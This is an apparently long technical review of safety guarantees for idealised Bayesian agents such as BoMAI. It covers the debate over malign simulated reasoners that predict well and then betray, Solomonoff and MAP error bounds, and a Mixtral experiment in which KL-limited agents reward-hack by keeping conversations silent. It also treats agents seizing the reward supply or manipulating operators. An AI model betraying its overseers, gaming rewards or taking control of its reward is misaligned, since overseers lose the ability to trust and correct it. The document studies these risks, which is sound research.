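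The true model can still take a very long time to lead. If the operator's replies and rewards carry 1,000 bits per episode, the true model can gain at most 1,000 bits per episode on a model that outputs random bits. A true model that starts 1.4 trillion bits behind, as in Christiano's example, therefore needs at least 1.4 billion episodes to catch up. Under the memory penalty of 26.6 bits per cell that the whole-lifetime memory bound requires for K = 20 and δ = 0.01, a true model with a trillion cells needs at least 26.6 billion episodes.

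When Dai asked what happens if β is very small, Cohen pointed out that random output is harmless. But the agent is useless while it believes such a model. It becomes useful when some better approximation takes the lead, probably long before the true model does. Cohen hoped that a modified form of the theorem would apply to this period. Treating the best approximation that runs within a given number of steps as the truth would make i₀ come much sooner. Cohen called this argument "shady". Its weak point is that the best approximation within a time limit may take many bits to describe, so the agent may prefer a shorter program that predicts almost as well but is not benign.

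### The shortest route to a good approximation

Dai and Christiano thought that this shorter program might well contain a reasoner, such as Dai's simulated aliens or a single scientist. The laws of physics may be simple, but a fast approximation to them probably needs many special methods. A direct program has to include all of these methods, while a reasoner can work them out.

If the direct program takes 1,000,000 bits and the reasoner takes 10,000, the reasoner starts 990,000 bits ahead. With a time penalty of β = 0.999, it could use about 690 million more steps per episode than the direct program before losing that lead. With β = 0.9, it could use about 6.5 million more.

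Dai compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. A program could contain the solution to every problem the robot must solve to reach another star, but the shortest program that gets it there is probably a general intelligence with a reason to go. That intelligence could have almost any final goal, since many goals would give it a reason to travel. Similarly, a simulated reasoner can have almost any goal that gives it a reason to predict well for a while.

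Cohen's main reply was that "predict well" is a shorter instruction than "predict well, then betray". Whatever method the simulated reasoner uses, some program runs it without the betrayal. Cohen expected good methods to have short descriptions, as many of humanity's most useful algorithms do.

Cohen also argued that the reasoner would be slower, and was 97% confident that running a method on a simulated computer at least doubles its running time. Christiano answered that the simulated physics could contain a flaw that lets its inhabitants run code directly on the underlying machine, though he agreed that only some machines allow this. Dai suggested that the program could have the most heavily used parts of the calculation built in. Cohen replied that building in more of the method brings the program closer to "predict accurately" with a betrayal added, which is longer than "predict accurately"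 alone.

This reply works when the betrayal is a separate piece of code that one could delete. In Christiano's scenario it is not separate, because the reasoner's own goals lead to both the good predictions and the betrayal. The honest alternative needs either a direct description of the method or a reasoner that only wants to predict, and each might take more bits to specify than a reasoner with whatever goals evolution produced. Christiano asked for a concrete search procedure that could find good approximations and that no goal-directed reasoner would beat on length and speed together. Cohen did not have a fully specified procedure, but thought a powerful heuristic search would have a short description.

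Dai also doubted that the designers could solve the problem by choosing β well. Ordinary computers seem to need exponential time to simulate quantum physics exactly, so the intended model might never lead within a reasonable time unless β is very close to 1. But then the time penalty hardly matters, and the shorter program leads. With a small β, the agent learns only crude models and can't answer hard questions. Some range in between may make the agent both safe and useful, but Dai pointed out that finding this range by trial and error wouldn't be safe. Cohen proposed starting with a small β and raising it toward that range, but the designers would still need to know where to stop.

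Cohen then sketched another scheme, in which the designers would keep β small and exclude models that use fewer than s steps per episode, raising s gradually until the agent performs at human level. If a malign model always takes longer than the corresponding benign one by at least a constant factor, the benign one should come into use first. The scheme depends on the same disputed claim about speed, and Cohen thought it needed more work.

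### Following one hypothesis or many

When Christiano asked why the chance of domination by planners was only one in five, Cohen gave a further reason, which applies only to MAP agents. In a mixture, the weights of malign hypotheses that favour the same action can add up. Cohen thought that a group of simulated planners with a tenth of the total weight, or even a fiftieth, could take control. A MAP agent, however, uses only the hypothesis with the most weight. If an honest hypothesis has 1% of the weight, a thousand malign ones with 0.01% each have no influence, although they total 10%.

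Christiano didn't see how this helped. He thought that for most possible laws of physics, the simplest good model would contain a planner, so the hypothesis with the most weight would probably contain one too. He also compared MAP to drawing one hypothesis at random from the prior, because luck largely determines which of many similar programs is slightly shorter. On that view, if malign hypotheses have 10% of the weight, a MAP agent has about a 10% chance of following one completely.

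MAP doesn't add up the weights of honest hypotheses either. It would select a malign hypothesis with 1% of the weight even if honest ones held the other 99% in smaller shares. So MAP removes the risk from a malign minority when an honest hypothesis clearly has the most weight, but it can also give complete control to a malign hypothesis that honest ones would outweigh in a mixture. Cohen's argument therefore depends on whether honest or malign programs are shorter.

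### The later rebuttal

Cohen and Hutter return to that question in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). Their learner predicts what a human would do, but the competition between hypotheses is the same. The simulated beings in Christiano's scenario have to decide which data to imitate, and according to Christiano, they would sample at random from important worlds that they could exploit. Cohen and Hutter point out that another hypothesis, with no beings in it, could sample from the same distribution directly.

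Both hypotheses must specify which world came up and where in that world the data come from. The only difference is that one describes the distribution, while the other describes a universe whose inhabitants temporarily use the distribution. Cohen and Hutter claim that the first description is much shorter. Even intelligent inhabitants would carry out the plan only if they were undeterred by what they would have to give up and by never being able to check whether it worked. If the second description were shorter, Cohen and Hutter add, we should believe that such inhabitants are supplying our own observations.

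They also correct an argument in Christiano's original essay. Christiano noted that a direct model uses many bits to specify the location of the data, and suggested that the beings might therefore do better. But beings who choose a location at random have only a small chance of picking the right one, which adds the same number of bits to their hypothesis.

The correction about location seems right for beings who sample in this way. The claim about the distribution is still an unquantified judgement, and Christiano and Dai had already disputed it in 2019. Christiano doubted that the beings' way of weighting worlds had a simpler form than the simplest physics that produces life. Dai argued that the beings would research the worlds they wanted to control rather than sample from some simple prior. Cohen then granted that a measure that accounts for which worlds the beings can control, and which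 are worth controlling, might take longer to describe than a program that starts out the same way and later betrays the agent. Cohen relied instead on the beings being slow. The 2025 rebuttal does not use running time, so it depends on the claim about length that Cohen was willing to give up.

Before a betrayal, only the prior separates the two hypotheses. If the direct sampler is three bits shorter, the version with beings has one-eighth of the sampler's weight, or 11% of the pair's total. A MAP agent would ignore that 11%, but a mixture would include it. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano considers the argument possibly rather than likely correct for the advanced AI systems that people will actually build.

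### Confidence that something will never happen

Even when the true hypothesis has the most weight, a mixture keeps some weight on hypotheses that match it until step N and then predict a disaster. Specifying one of these takes only a few more bits than specifying the true hypothesis, plus the bits that specify N. After t steps without a disaster, only those with N above t remain. But as long as t is below BB(k), some N above t can be specified in at most k bits. Ignoring constant factors, the probability the agent gives to a future disaster therefore stays above 2^-k until about step BB(k).

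Confidence in a statement about the whole future can grow more slowly than any computable function, a result that Ebtekar and Cohen credit to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a 2020 paper by Cohen and Hutter. If an agent defers to a mentor when it predicts a risk of disaster, and waits to be confident about the whole future before it stops, it might defer for longer than anyone could compute.

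Confidence about the near future grows much faster. Suppose the true environment never gives a negative reward. Let α_t be the probability that the mixture assigns, after step t, to the reward s steps later being negative or missing. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that

expected value of α₀ + α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ s · ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight on the truth. The same bound holds for any event that never occurs in the true environment.

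The reason is clearest for s = 1. Whenever the mixture gives probability α to something impossible, at most 1 − α is left for what can happen. The expected log-likelihood of the truth then increases relative to that of the mixture by at least ln(1/(1 − α)), which is at least α. The total gain can't exceed ln(1/w), because the mixture always gives the data at least w times the probability that the truth gives it. For larger s, the comparison is between predictions over blocks of s steps. Each step belongs to at most s overlapping blocks, which gives the factor of s.

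If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, ln(1/w) is about 69. In expectation, the agent then assigns a probability of at least 1% to a disaster on the next step at most about 6,900 times. For a disaster 1,000 steps ahead, the limit is about 6.9 million times. Over the first billion steps, the average probability it assigns to a disaster 1,000 steps ahead is at most about 0.007%.

The theorem's argument requires accurate predictions about the whole future, not just the near future, which is also why i₀ has no useful general bound. In Hutter's example of n ones followed by zeros, the MAP predictor lacks that accuracy until the first zero appears. A truth of K bits can specify an n of roughly BB(K), so no computable function of K can bound how long a MAP predictor takes to become accurate about the whole future.

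## What a bound on total error limits

Errors in predicting the next step are easier to bound than errors in predicting the whole future. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the mixture predictor's one-step errors have a finite expected sum, whatever computable process generates the data. The theorem is the main reason for treating the universal prior as a good basis for prediction. It is much less useful for safety, because the harm from an error depends on when it happens and what its consequences are.

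### Solomonoff's bound

Suppose the data have two possible symbols, like the green and red of the lamp. Let μₜ and ξₜ be the probabilities that the truth and the mixture give to green at step t, after the same history. If the true hypothesis takes K bits to describe, then

expected value of (ξ₁ − μ₁)² + (ξ₂ − μ₂)² + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K.

For a 100-bit truth, the right-hand side is about 35. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) states the theorem for any countable class of hypotheses and any finite set of symbols. The expected sum of squared errors over all symbols and steps is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight on the truth. With w = 2^-K, this is K · ln 2. When there are only two symbols, the errors on green and red are the same size, so the sum counts each squared error twice. Halving the bound gives the first formula.

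The proof starts from the fact that the mixture gives every history h at least w times the probability that the truth gives it, so ln(μ(h)/ξ(h)) never exceeds ln(1/w). This logarithm is a sum with one term per step. The expected value of each term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the mixture's prediction from the true one:

μₜ(green) · ln(μₜ(green)/ξₜ(green)) + μₜ(red) · ln(μₜ(red)/ξₜ(red)).

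The KL divergence is always at least as large as the sum of the squared differences between the two predictions. So the squared errors can't add up to more than ln(1/w) either.

In the lamp example, w is 1/4, and the bound on the total squared error for green is (ln 4)/2, or 0.69. The first prediction is 42% instead of 67%, which adds 0.0625 to the total.

When the true sequence is deterministic, there is a simpler version, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also gives. If ξₜ now stands for the probability that the mixture gives to the symbol that actually comes next, then

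(1 − ξ₁) + (1 − ξ₂) + … ≤ ln(1/w).

A predictor that draws each prediction at random from the mixture is wrong at step t with probability 1 − ξₜ. Summing these probabilities over all steps gives its expected number of errors. If the truth takes 100 bits to describe, that number is at most 69, however long the predictor runs.

This bound is excellent over a long run, since sixty-nine deviations in a billion steps is an error rate of about 7 in 100 million. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls Solomonoff's theorem the key result that justifies using the predictor on long sequences of low complexity.

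### When the errors come and what they cost

For a simple class of hypotheses, such as coins with different fixed biases, a statistician can say how accurate a prediction will be after n observations. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that the universality of Solomonoff's predictor rules out useful bounds on the error at a particular time. Its class of hypotheses is so large that it includes sequences that change at any given step. Poland and Hutter add that a finite sum of squared errors doesn't imply a rate of convergence, since the errors need not shrink steadily.

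Chernov and colleagues do prove a bound on the error that remains after l observations. Up to a constant, the expected remaining total is at most

(K(μ | past) + K(l)) · ln 2,

where K(μ | past) is the number of bits needed to describe the truth to somebody who already has the past data, and K(l) is the number needed to specify l. In one of their examples, every observation is the same picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each with one of 16.8 million colours. A picture with no regularities takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so Solomonoff's original bound would allow millions of errors. But a single observation contains the whole picture, and the new bound drops to a constant after the first step.

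So the predictor may learn ordinary facts far sooner than the original bound suggests. But the constant isn't zero, and the bound doesn't determine at which later steps the remaining error will appear.

The cost of an error enters through a second theorem. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers a decision-maker who picks the option with the lowest expected loss under the mixture. Let L be the total expected loss, and L* the total for somebody who knows the truth. Then

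√L ≤ √L* + √(2 · ln(1/w)).

If the informed decision-maker loses nothing, L is at most 2 · ln(1/w), or about 139 for a 100-bit truth. The theorem requires the loss at each step to lie between 0 and 1, so a loss of 1 has to represent the worst possible outcome. If that outcome is a catastrophe, the theorem permits losses equivalent to 139 catastrophes. Changing the unit so that an ordinary mistake is a loss of 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of a million raises the bound to 139 million, which still allows 139 catastrophes.

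In this setting, the decisions also don't influence the data, so a mistake can't destroy the decision-maker or make the next mistake more likely.

### Hypotheses that wait

A malign hypothesis keeps its prior odds against the truth until it deviates. Suppose a deterministic truth takes 100 bits, and a malign hypothesis takes 103 bits and first deviates at step one million. The odds stay at 8 to 1 in favour of the truth until that step.

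Meanwhile, the malign hypothesis starts with a weight of about 10⁻³¹, but its share of the remaining weight grows as the data rule out its competitors. If only these two hypotheses survive, its share is 1/9, and a predictor that samples from the mixture deviates at step one million with a probability of 11%.

The disagreement between the two hypotheses adds nothing to the total error during the wait. The deviation then adds 1/9. A deviation at any later step would add the same amount if that step took no more bits to specify.

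The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes far fewer bits to specify than a typical number near it, so a hypothesis that matches the truth until step 2¹⁰⁰⁰ can have far more weight than one that matches it until a typical step nearby. The mixture's false predictions of this kind are therefore concentrated at steps with short descriptions.

### The chance of a flawless record

This example, which does not come from the literature, combines many such hypotheses. It has 33 deterministic hypotheses with equal prior weight, of which one is true and 32 are malign. Each malign hypothesis makes one wrong prediction, at a different time from the others, and is refuted when the true symbol appears. The predictor samples each prediction from the mixture and then sees the true symbol, even when its own prediction was wrong.

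When the first malign hypothesis deviates, it has 1/33 of the weight, so the predictor deviates with probability 1/33. At the next deviation 32 hypotheses are left, and the probability is 1/32. At the last, only the truth and one malign hypothesis remain, and it is 1/2. The expected number of deviations is

1/33 + 1/32 + … + 1/2 ≈ 3.09,

which is within the bound of ln 33 ≈ 3.50. The chance that the predictor never deviates is

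32/33 · 31/32 · … · 1/2 = 1/33,

or about 3%.

Most of the expected deviations come late, with 0.65 in the first 16 occasions and 2.44 in the last 16. The predictor has a 52% chance of getting through the first 16 without a deviation. If it gets through the first 31, it still has a 50% chance of deviating on the last one. By then the truth and the one remaining malign hypothesis each have 50% of its weight, up from 3% at the start.

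If all 32 malign hypotheses deviated at the same step, the expected number of deviations would fall to 32/33, or 0.97. The chance of a flawless record would still be 1/33.

This follows from a general fact about deterministic truths. The probability that the sampling predictor makes no deviation in the first n steps is the product of the probabilities it gives to the true symbols, and this product is the mixture's probability for the first n symbols of the true sequence:

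P(no deviation in the first n steps) = ξ₁ · ξ₂ · … · ξₙ = ξ(first n true symbols) ≥ w.

The proof of Solomonoff's bound begins with this inequality. As Hutter points out, the mixture's probability for the true sequence falls as n grows but converges to a limit no lower than w. If every hypothesis is deterministic, that limit is the total prior weight of the hypotheses that never deviate from the true sequence. If the true hypothesis is the only one that never deviates, the chance of making no errors is exactly w. That chance is about one in a million for a 20-bit true hypothesis and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for a 100-bit one.

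If a predictor's chance of a flawless record is p, its expected number of deviations is at most ln(1/p). For p = 99%, that cap is about 0.01. But a cap on expected deviations does not by itself make a flawless record likely. A cap of 3.5, for example, is compatible with a 97% chance of at least one deviation.

Many of the early deviations would be harmless, and designers could let the predictor observe real data before anybody relies on it. The same formula then applies from the handover, with the current weight on the truth in place of w. But this observation period removes only the hypotheses that deviate during it. Suppose the hypotheses that deviate only after the handover together have r times the weight of the truth. The chance of a flawless record after the handover is then at most 1/(1 + r), unless other hypotheses that never deviate also have weight. A whole-lifetime guarantee with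 δ = 0.01 would require r to be no more than about 0.01, which Solomonoff's theorem does not ensure.

A predictor that follows the weighted majority, by contrast, is safer against scattered deviations than against simultaneous ones. When the malign hypotheses in the example deviate one at a time, the majority outvotes each of them until the last, when there is a tie. If all 32 make the same false prediction at the same step, the majority is certain to be wrong, so the predictor has no chance of a flawless record.

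### How many errors a MAP predictor can make

Suppose that in the 33-hypothesis example each malign hypothesis has slightly more weight than the truth, and that those that deviate earlier have more weight than those that deviate later. A MAP predictor follows the first malign hypothesis until it deviates, then switches to the second, and so on, making all 32 possible deviations before it reaches the truth.

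| Predictor | Malign hypotheses deviate one at a time | All deviate together, with the same false prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the mixture | 3.09 expected deviations | 0.97 expected deviations |
| Follows the weighted majority | 0, or 1 if it loses the final tie | 1 |
| MAP | 0 to 32, depending on the order of weights | 0 if the truth is heaviest, otherwise 1 |

The number of errors depends heavily on the order of the weights. If the last hypothesis to deviate is also the heaviest, the MAP predictor makes only one error. If the order is random, the next hypothesis to deviate is the heaviest one remaining with probability 1/33, then 1/32, and so on, so the expected number of errors is again 3.09. Among hypotheses that differ only in when they deviate, the universal prior tends to produce the bad order, with more weight on those that deviate earlier, because an early date usually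 takes fewer bits to specify than a late one.

Poland and Hutter prove that the expected total squared error of a MAP predictor is at most 21/w. For a 20-bit truth, this bound is about 22 million, compared with 14 for the mixture. They also show that no general bound can be smaller than a constant times 1/w. In their example, the true sequence is all ones, and each of N − 1 equally weighted rivals switches from ones to zeros at its own step. They use a variant of MAP that finds the heaviest hypothesis separately for each possible next symbol. At every step until the last rival fails, this predictor gives both symbols a probability of 1/2, so its total squared error is (N − 1)/2. With N = 33 that is 16, while the mixture's total is about 1.2.

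Large totals aren't always this bad. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the hypotheses are coins with slightly different biases, and the MAP predictor's total error is again of order 1/w. But the error at each step quickly becomes small, and the sum is large only because the error has a long tail, which they consider tolerable in practice. With the switching rivals, the error stays large for about 1/w steps, and they call this case critical. In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, an earlier and shorter version of the work, they had used the same example to conclude that Bayes mixtures can be superior to MAP in general.

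This matters for BoMAI because it plans with a MAP world-model. Each malign hypothesis with more weight than the truth could determine BoMAI's plans in turn, and the theorems allow on the order of 1/w such hypotheses.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about one of his later designs, Michael Cohen accepted that MAP errors can grow with 1/w but thought the worst case unrealistic at the start of learning. He argued that if the first observation were a paragraph of English, at least half of the models heavier than the truth would fail to predict it. If each observation removes a constant fraction of the heavier models, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Once the crude models are gone, the remaining models might deviate one at a time, but by then the weight on the truth would be much higher than w.

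If the remaining malign hypotheses together have r times the truth's weight, at most r of them can be heavier than the truth, so a MAP predictor makes at most about r further deviations. For a predictor that samples from the mixture, the expected number is at most ln(1 + r). With r = 1,000, these bounds are about 1,000 and 7. Cohen's argument therefore replaces 1/w with r, which could be a huge improvement, but it gives no value for r. In the same thread, Paul Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

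### Actions the agent never takes

Solomonoff's bound covers an agent's predictions of every observation that might follow its chosen action, including observations that don't occur, but not its predictions about other actions, which remain untested.

Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons at each step and cares only about the next reward. Button A always gives a reward of 0.6. The agent assigns equal weight to the true hypothesis, that button B gives 0 and does permanent damage, and a false one, that B gives 1 and does no damage. It therefore expects 0.5 from B and presses A. Both hypotheses predict the result of pressing A perfectly, so after a million presses the agent has made no prediction errors but still considers the two hypotheses equally likely.

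Now suppose that A's payment falls to 0.4, as both hypotheses predicted. The agent presses B and learns the truth about B by doing the damage. It had given probability 1/2 to the reward it receives, so the error at that step is 1/2, which is below the bound of ln 2, or about 0.69.

An untested belief can also be too pessimistic. If B were the better button and the rival hypothesis wrongly predicted a loss, the agent might press A forever. Ebtekar and Cohen cite Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's result that a Bayes-optimal agent may never become optimal, even in the limit, if it expects to lose too much by exploring. Such an agent could have zero total error throughout.

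### Staying close to an imitator

Designers might try to avoid untested actions by training an imitator to predict what a trusted human would do, then allowing the agent to depart from the imitator only slightly. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model to predict text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. The usual measure of this divergence is KL(agent‖imitator). It is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the imitator's, when the agent chooses the actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

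*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping an agent close to a Bayesian imitator of a human may not keep it close to the human. Solomonoff's bound limits KL(human‖imitator), which is large if the imitator gives too little probability to what the human does. Safety requires a small KL(agent‖human), which is large if the agent does things the human wouldn't. KL(agent‖human) can be large even when KL(human‖imitator) and KL(agent‖imitator) are both small.

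For example, suppose the human never takes a certain action, and the imitator, which can't rule it out, gives it a probability of 1%. The human's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the human, because the agent sometimes does what the human never does. Even an agent that always takes the action diverges from the imitator by only ln 100, or 4.6 nats. In general, if the imitator gives a course of action probability p, an agent that always follows it diverges from the imitator by ln(1/p) nats.

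The main theorem says how high p is for a course of action that earns nearly the maximum reward. Let U be the agent's utility function, such as the sum of its rewards, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Let v be any value below the highest expected utility available. Then there is a policy with expected utility above v whose divergence from the imitator, over the whole rest of the agent's life, is less than

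K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d bits.

Each K is the length of the shortest program that computes the item in brackets, ξ(h) is the mixture's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant. The third term appears because the proof needs this number to search for a good enough policy. One can often choose v so that the product is simple.

The proof pairs every hypothesis ν about the human with another, ν′, under which the human behaves as in ν until E happens and then follows a policy with expected utility above v. ν′ is longer than ν by only the extra bits in the formula. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until E occurs, so earlier data cannot change the odds between them. If the extra length is 50 bits, then when E occurs the imitator assigns a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰ to the human pursuing maximum reward from then on. The agent can make this behaviour certain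 with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 50 bits, or about 35 nats.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula. More data can help only by including more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The event can be as trivial as reaching a particular step number. An agent whose error is limited only in total over its lifetime can imitate the human until such a step and use its allowed error then.

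Cohen and colleagues rely on other work, not the theorem, to argue that near-maximal reward is harmful. They consider a setting in which the agent can permanently get almost all the possible reward only by taking control of the reward supply, and they assume that the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy. Under those assumptions, the human's caution offers no protection if the budget exceeds the bound, because a policy with near-maximal expected reward is available and an ideal optimiser would choose it or one that scores at least as well.

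Switching to another measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. With a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward, even if the imitator is perfect. A KL limit at least rules out any action that the imitator gives zero probability, but a universal mixture gives almost nothing zero probability.

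### An experiment with a language model

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. They used the base version, which was trained only to predict text. In a simulated conversation, the agent wrote the teacher's lines and the base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

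The base model also served as the imitator. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a good setting. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built a policy network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, and raised the budget gradually during training. They trained three agents with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

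The agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student often said nothing in reply, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation, and the agent received 0.5 for each empty reply. The 20-nat agents used much of their 20 nats on the first few empty turns. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it used very few nats. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. The 10-nat agents had too few nats to make that switch and only partly succeeded in keeping the conversation silent.

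Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts without access to the rewards. It rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of pairs and better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. It rated the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make an event certain even if the base model gives it a probability of only about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the base model but further than that from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict. This is their judgement, as they didn't measure how often such conversations occur in the training data.

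Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens while keeping the total budget the same. The share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, even though the average divergence per token had halved. After the agent has used the divergence needed to switch to silence, a longer conversation just contains more silence. They therefore recommend that developers track the total divergence rather than the average per token.

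The experiment supports only part of the theory. An optimiser pushed an imitator into silence, a simple pattern that people rarely follow, for a small total penalty. This doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral also isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and the agents taught badly without waiting for an unprecedented event or causing a catastrophe.

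Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with one that asks a human for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. They could not test this, because nobody yet had a practical way to approximate such an imitator.

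## Whether one catastrophic deviation defeats the guarantee

The limit theorem for BoMAI and Solomonoff's bound both leave room for some bad steps. How much this matters depends on what a single bad step can do. The case against relying on a limit theorem goes as follows:

1. The theorem allows any finite number of bad episodes before i₀.
2. It describes an agent that runs for infinitely many episodes and learns from each one, on a computer that works, with an operator who keeps replying.
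3. A single bad episode could end this process, by destroying the computer, killing the operator, or leaving nobody able to correct the agent.
4. So the theorem doesn't exclude the disaster that people wanted it to exclude.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano said the result rests on an implicit assumption that "nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time". Wei Dai, who had pointed out that even one malign episode could be a disaster, asked whether the paper stated this assumption anywhere. Dai thought people need either a guarantee that every episode is benign or a bound on the utility they could lose.

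The theorem can technically be true even if something goes irreversibly wrong. Suppose a catastrophe leaves the computer running in a world where nobody replies. In the true hypothesis, the text then goes blank and the reward stays at 0. The agent soon predicts blanks accurately, and its model can be benign from then on, as the theorem states. If the catastrophe destroys the computer instead, the mathematical agent no longer describes anything real, so the theorem doesn't apply.

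The size of the problem depends on how many bad episodes there are and how likely each is to do permanent damage, and the theorem gives neither number. If each bad episode independently has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, an agent with 10 of them has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. With 100 the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 it is about one in 23,000.

Fixing the design after each failure may not help. Dai imagined that the agent has several ways to manipulate its operator, some of them existentially catastrophic. If there are ten ways, one of them catastrophic, and the agent is equally likely to find any that still works, a team that abandons the design after the first failure runs a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the team instead blocks each way after the agent finds it and tries again, the risk reaches 50% by the fifth failure. Cohen's view that harm outside the room would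 be a surprising accident implies that the catastrophic share is much smaller than one in ten.

### When a bound on errors is enough

A bound on lost utility has to take the cost of errors into account. Let pₜ be the probability of an error at step t, cₜ the most harm that an error at that step can do, and c the largest of these costs. Then

expected harm ≤ p₁ · c₁ + p₂ · c₂ + … ≤ c · (p₁ + p₂ + …).

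A total-error bound limits the sum in the brackets. If the truth is deterministic and takes 100 bits to describe, and the predictor samples from the mixture, that sum is at most 69. The bound is useful only if c is small enough.

Suppose an ordinary error costs at most $100. If all steps are ordinary, the expected harm is at most $6,900, however long the predictor runs. Now suppose one step in a million is critical, and an error there can cost $10 billion. The bound rises to $690 billion. If errors were no more common at critical steps than at others, those steps would contribute only about $690,000. But a malign hypothesis makes its errors where they do the most harm, and the bound on total errors is the same whether or not they are concentrated at critical steps. To keep the expected harm from critical steps below $1 million, the designers would need to show that at most 0.0001 errors are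 expected at those steps.

The problem can be worse when the guarantee compares a predictor with a person instead of with the truth. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano considers a predictor that performs at least as well as a human in total. Suppose it also predicts some trivial detail much better than humans do. It could earn a "point" each time it gets the detail right, then use a point to offset a completely wrong prediction about something important.

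Suppose a human gives a probability of 50% to each of two outcomes of a trivial event, and the predictor gives 99% to the one that occurs. On a logarithmic score, the predictor gains log₂(0.99/0.5), or about 0.99 bits, over the human. If the predictor then gives only 1% to the true answer to an important question, and the human is almost certain of that answer, the predictor loses about log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. Seven trivial successes therefore outweigh one disastrous error, and there may be far more trivial details than important questions.

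Christiano calls this "a very unnatural behavior" and suggests also requiring the predictor to do as well as a human who can consult it but can fall back on their own judgement for important decisions. He finds this remedy unsatisfying too.

### Low-stakes decisions

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano turns the condition on costs into a definition. Stakes are low when a few decisions can't do much harm, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't corrupt their training or seize resources before people have time to collect new data and retrain them.

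More formally, an AI makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if it makes decision y at step t and behaves as it should from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make to this quantity, and let k be the delay, in steps, before a model trained on the latest data can take over. The goal is a total utility that falls short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times

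ρ · k · √T.

Uₜ is calculated assuming good behaviour after step t, so a mistake that good behaviour can later repair has little effect on it. A mistake that prevents all later correction changes Uₜ substantially and so raises ρ.

Christiano's argument for the bound is easiest to follow when k = 1. He starts with a sequence in which every decision is aligned and replaces the decisions, in order, with the AI's actual ones. Each replacement reduces expected utility by Uₜ(aligned decision) − Uₜ(actual decision). After T replacements, the sequence is the one the AI produced, so the total shortfall is the sum of these differences. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, keeps such a sum within a constant times ρ√T if the loss function is convex. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, and Christiano offers only a heuristic argument that something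 similar holds for them.

With ρ = $100, a delay of k = 1,000 decisions and a total of T = 1 billion decisions, the bound ρ · k · √T is about $3.2 billion, or $3 per decision. With ρ = $10 billion, the bound is still valid, but it is about $3 × 10¹⁷, far more than all the wealth in the world, so it doesn't rule out any loss that could actually occur.

Low-stakes decisions can still lead to a terrible result. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps. Those steps can still end badly if people can't understand what the AI is doing. The bound doesn't prevent this, because its argument assumes that training can measure Uₜ. Retraining can correct a small harm only if a person or some part of the training process detects that it is a harm.

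### Cosmic rays and certainty

Designers might instead look for a guarantee that every episode is benign. In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen argues that no such guarantee could hold with probability 1, even for an agent with an excellent design.

Suppose an agent correctly understands which observations are evidence of what humanity would want on reflection. It can learn almost any set of values, depending on what it observes, so some finite sequence of observations would convince it that every human is better off dead. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a positive probability that they will flip exactly the bits needed to produce that sequence. The probability that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime is therefore less than 1.

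The argument doesn't rule out safety in the limit. Over a long period, the share of bits that cosmic rays flip should settle at a tiny value, and Cohen expects a competent learner to cope with that error rate.

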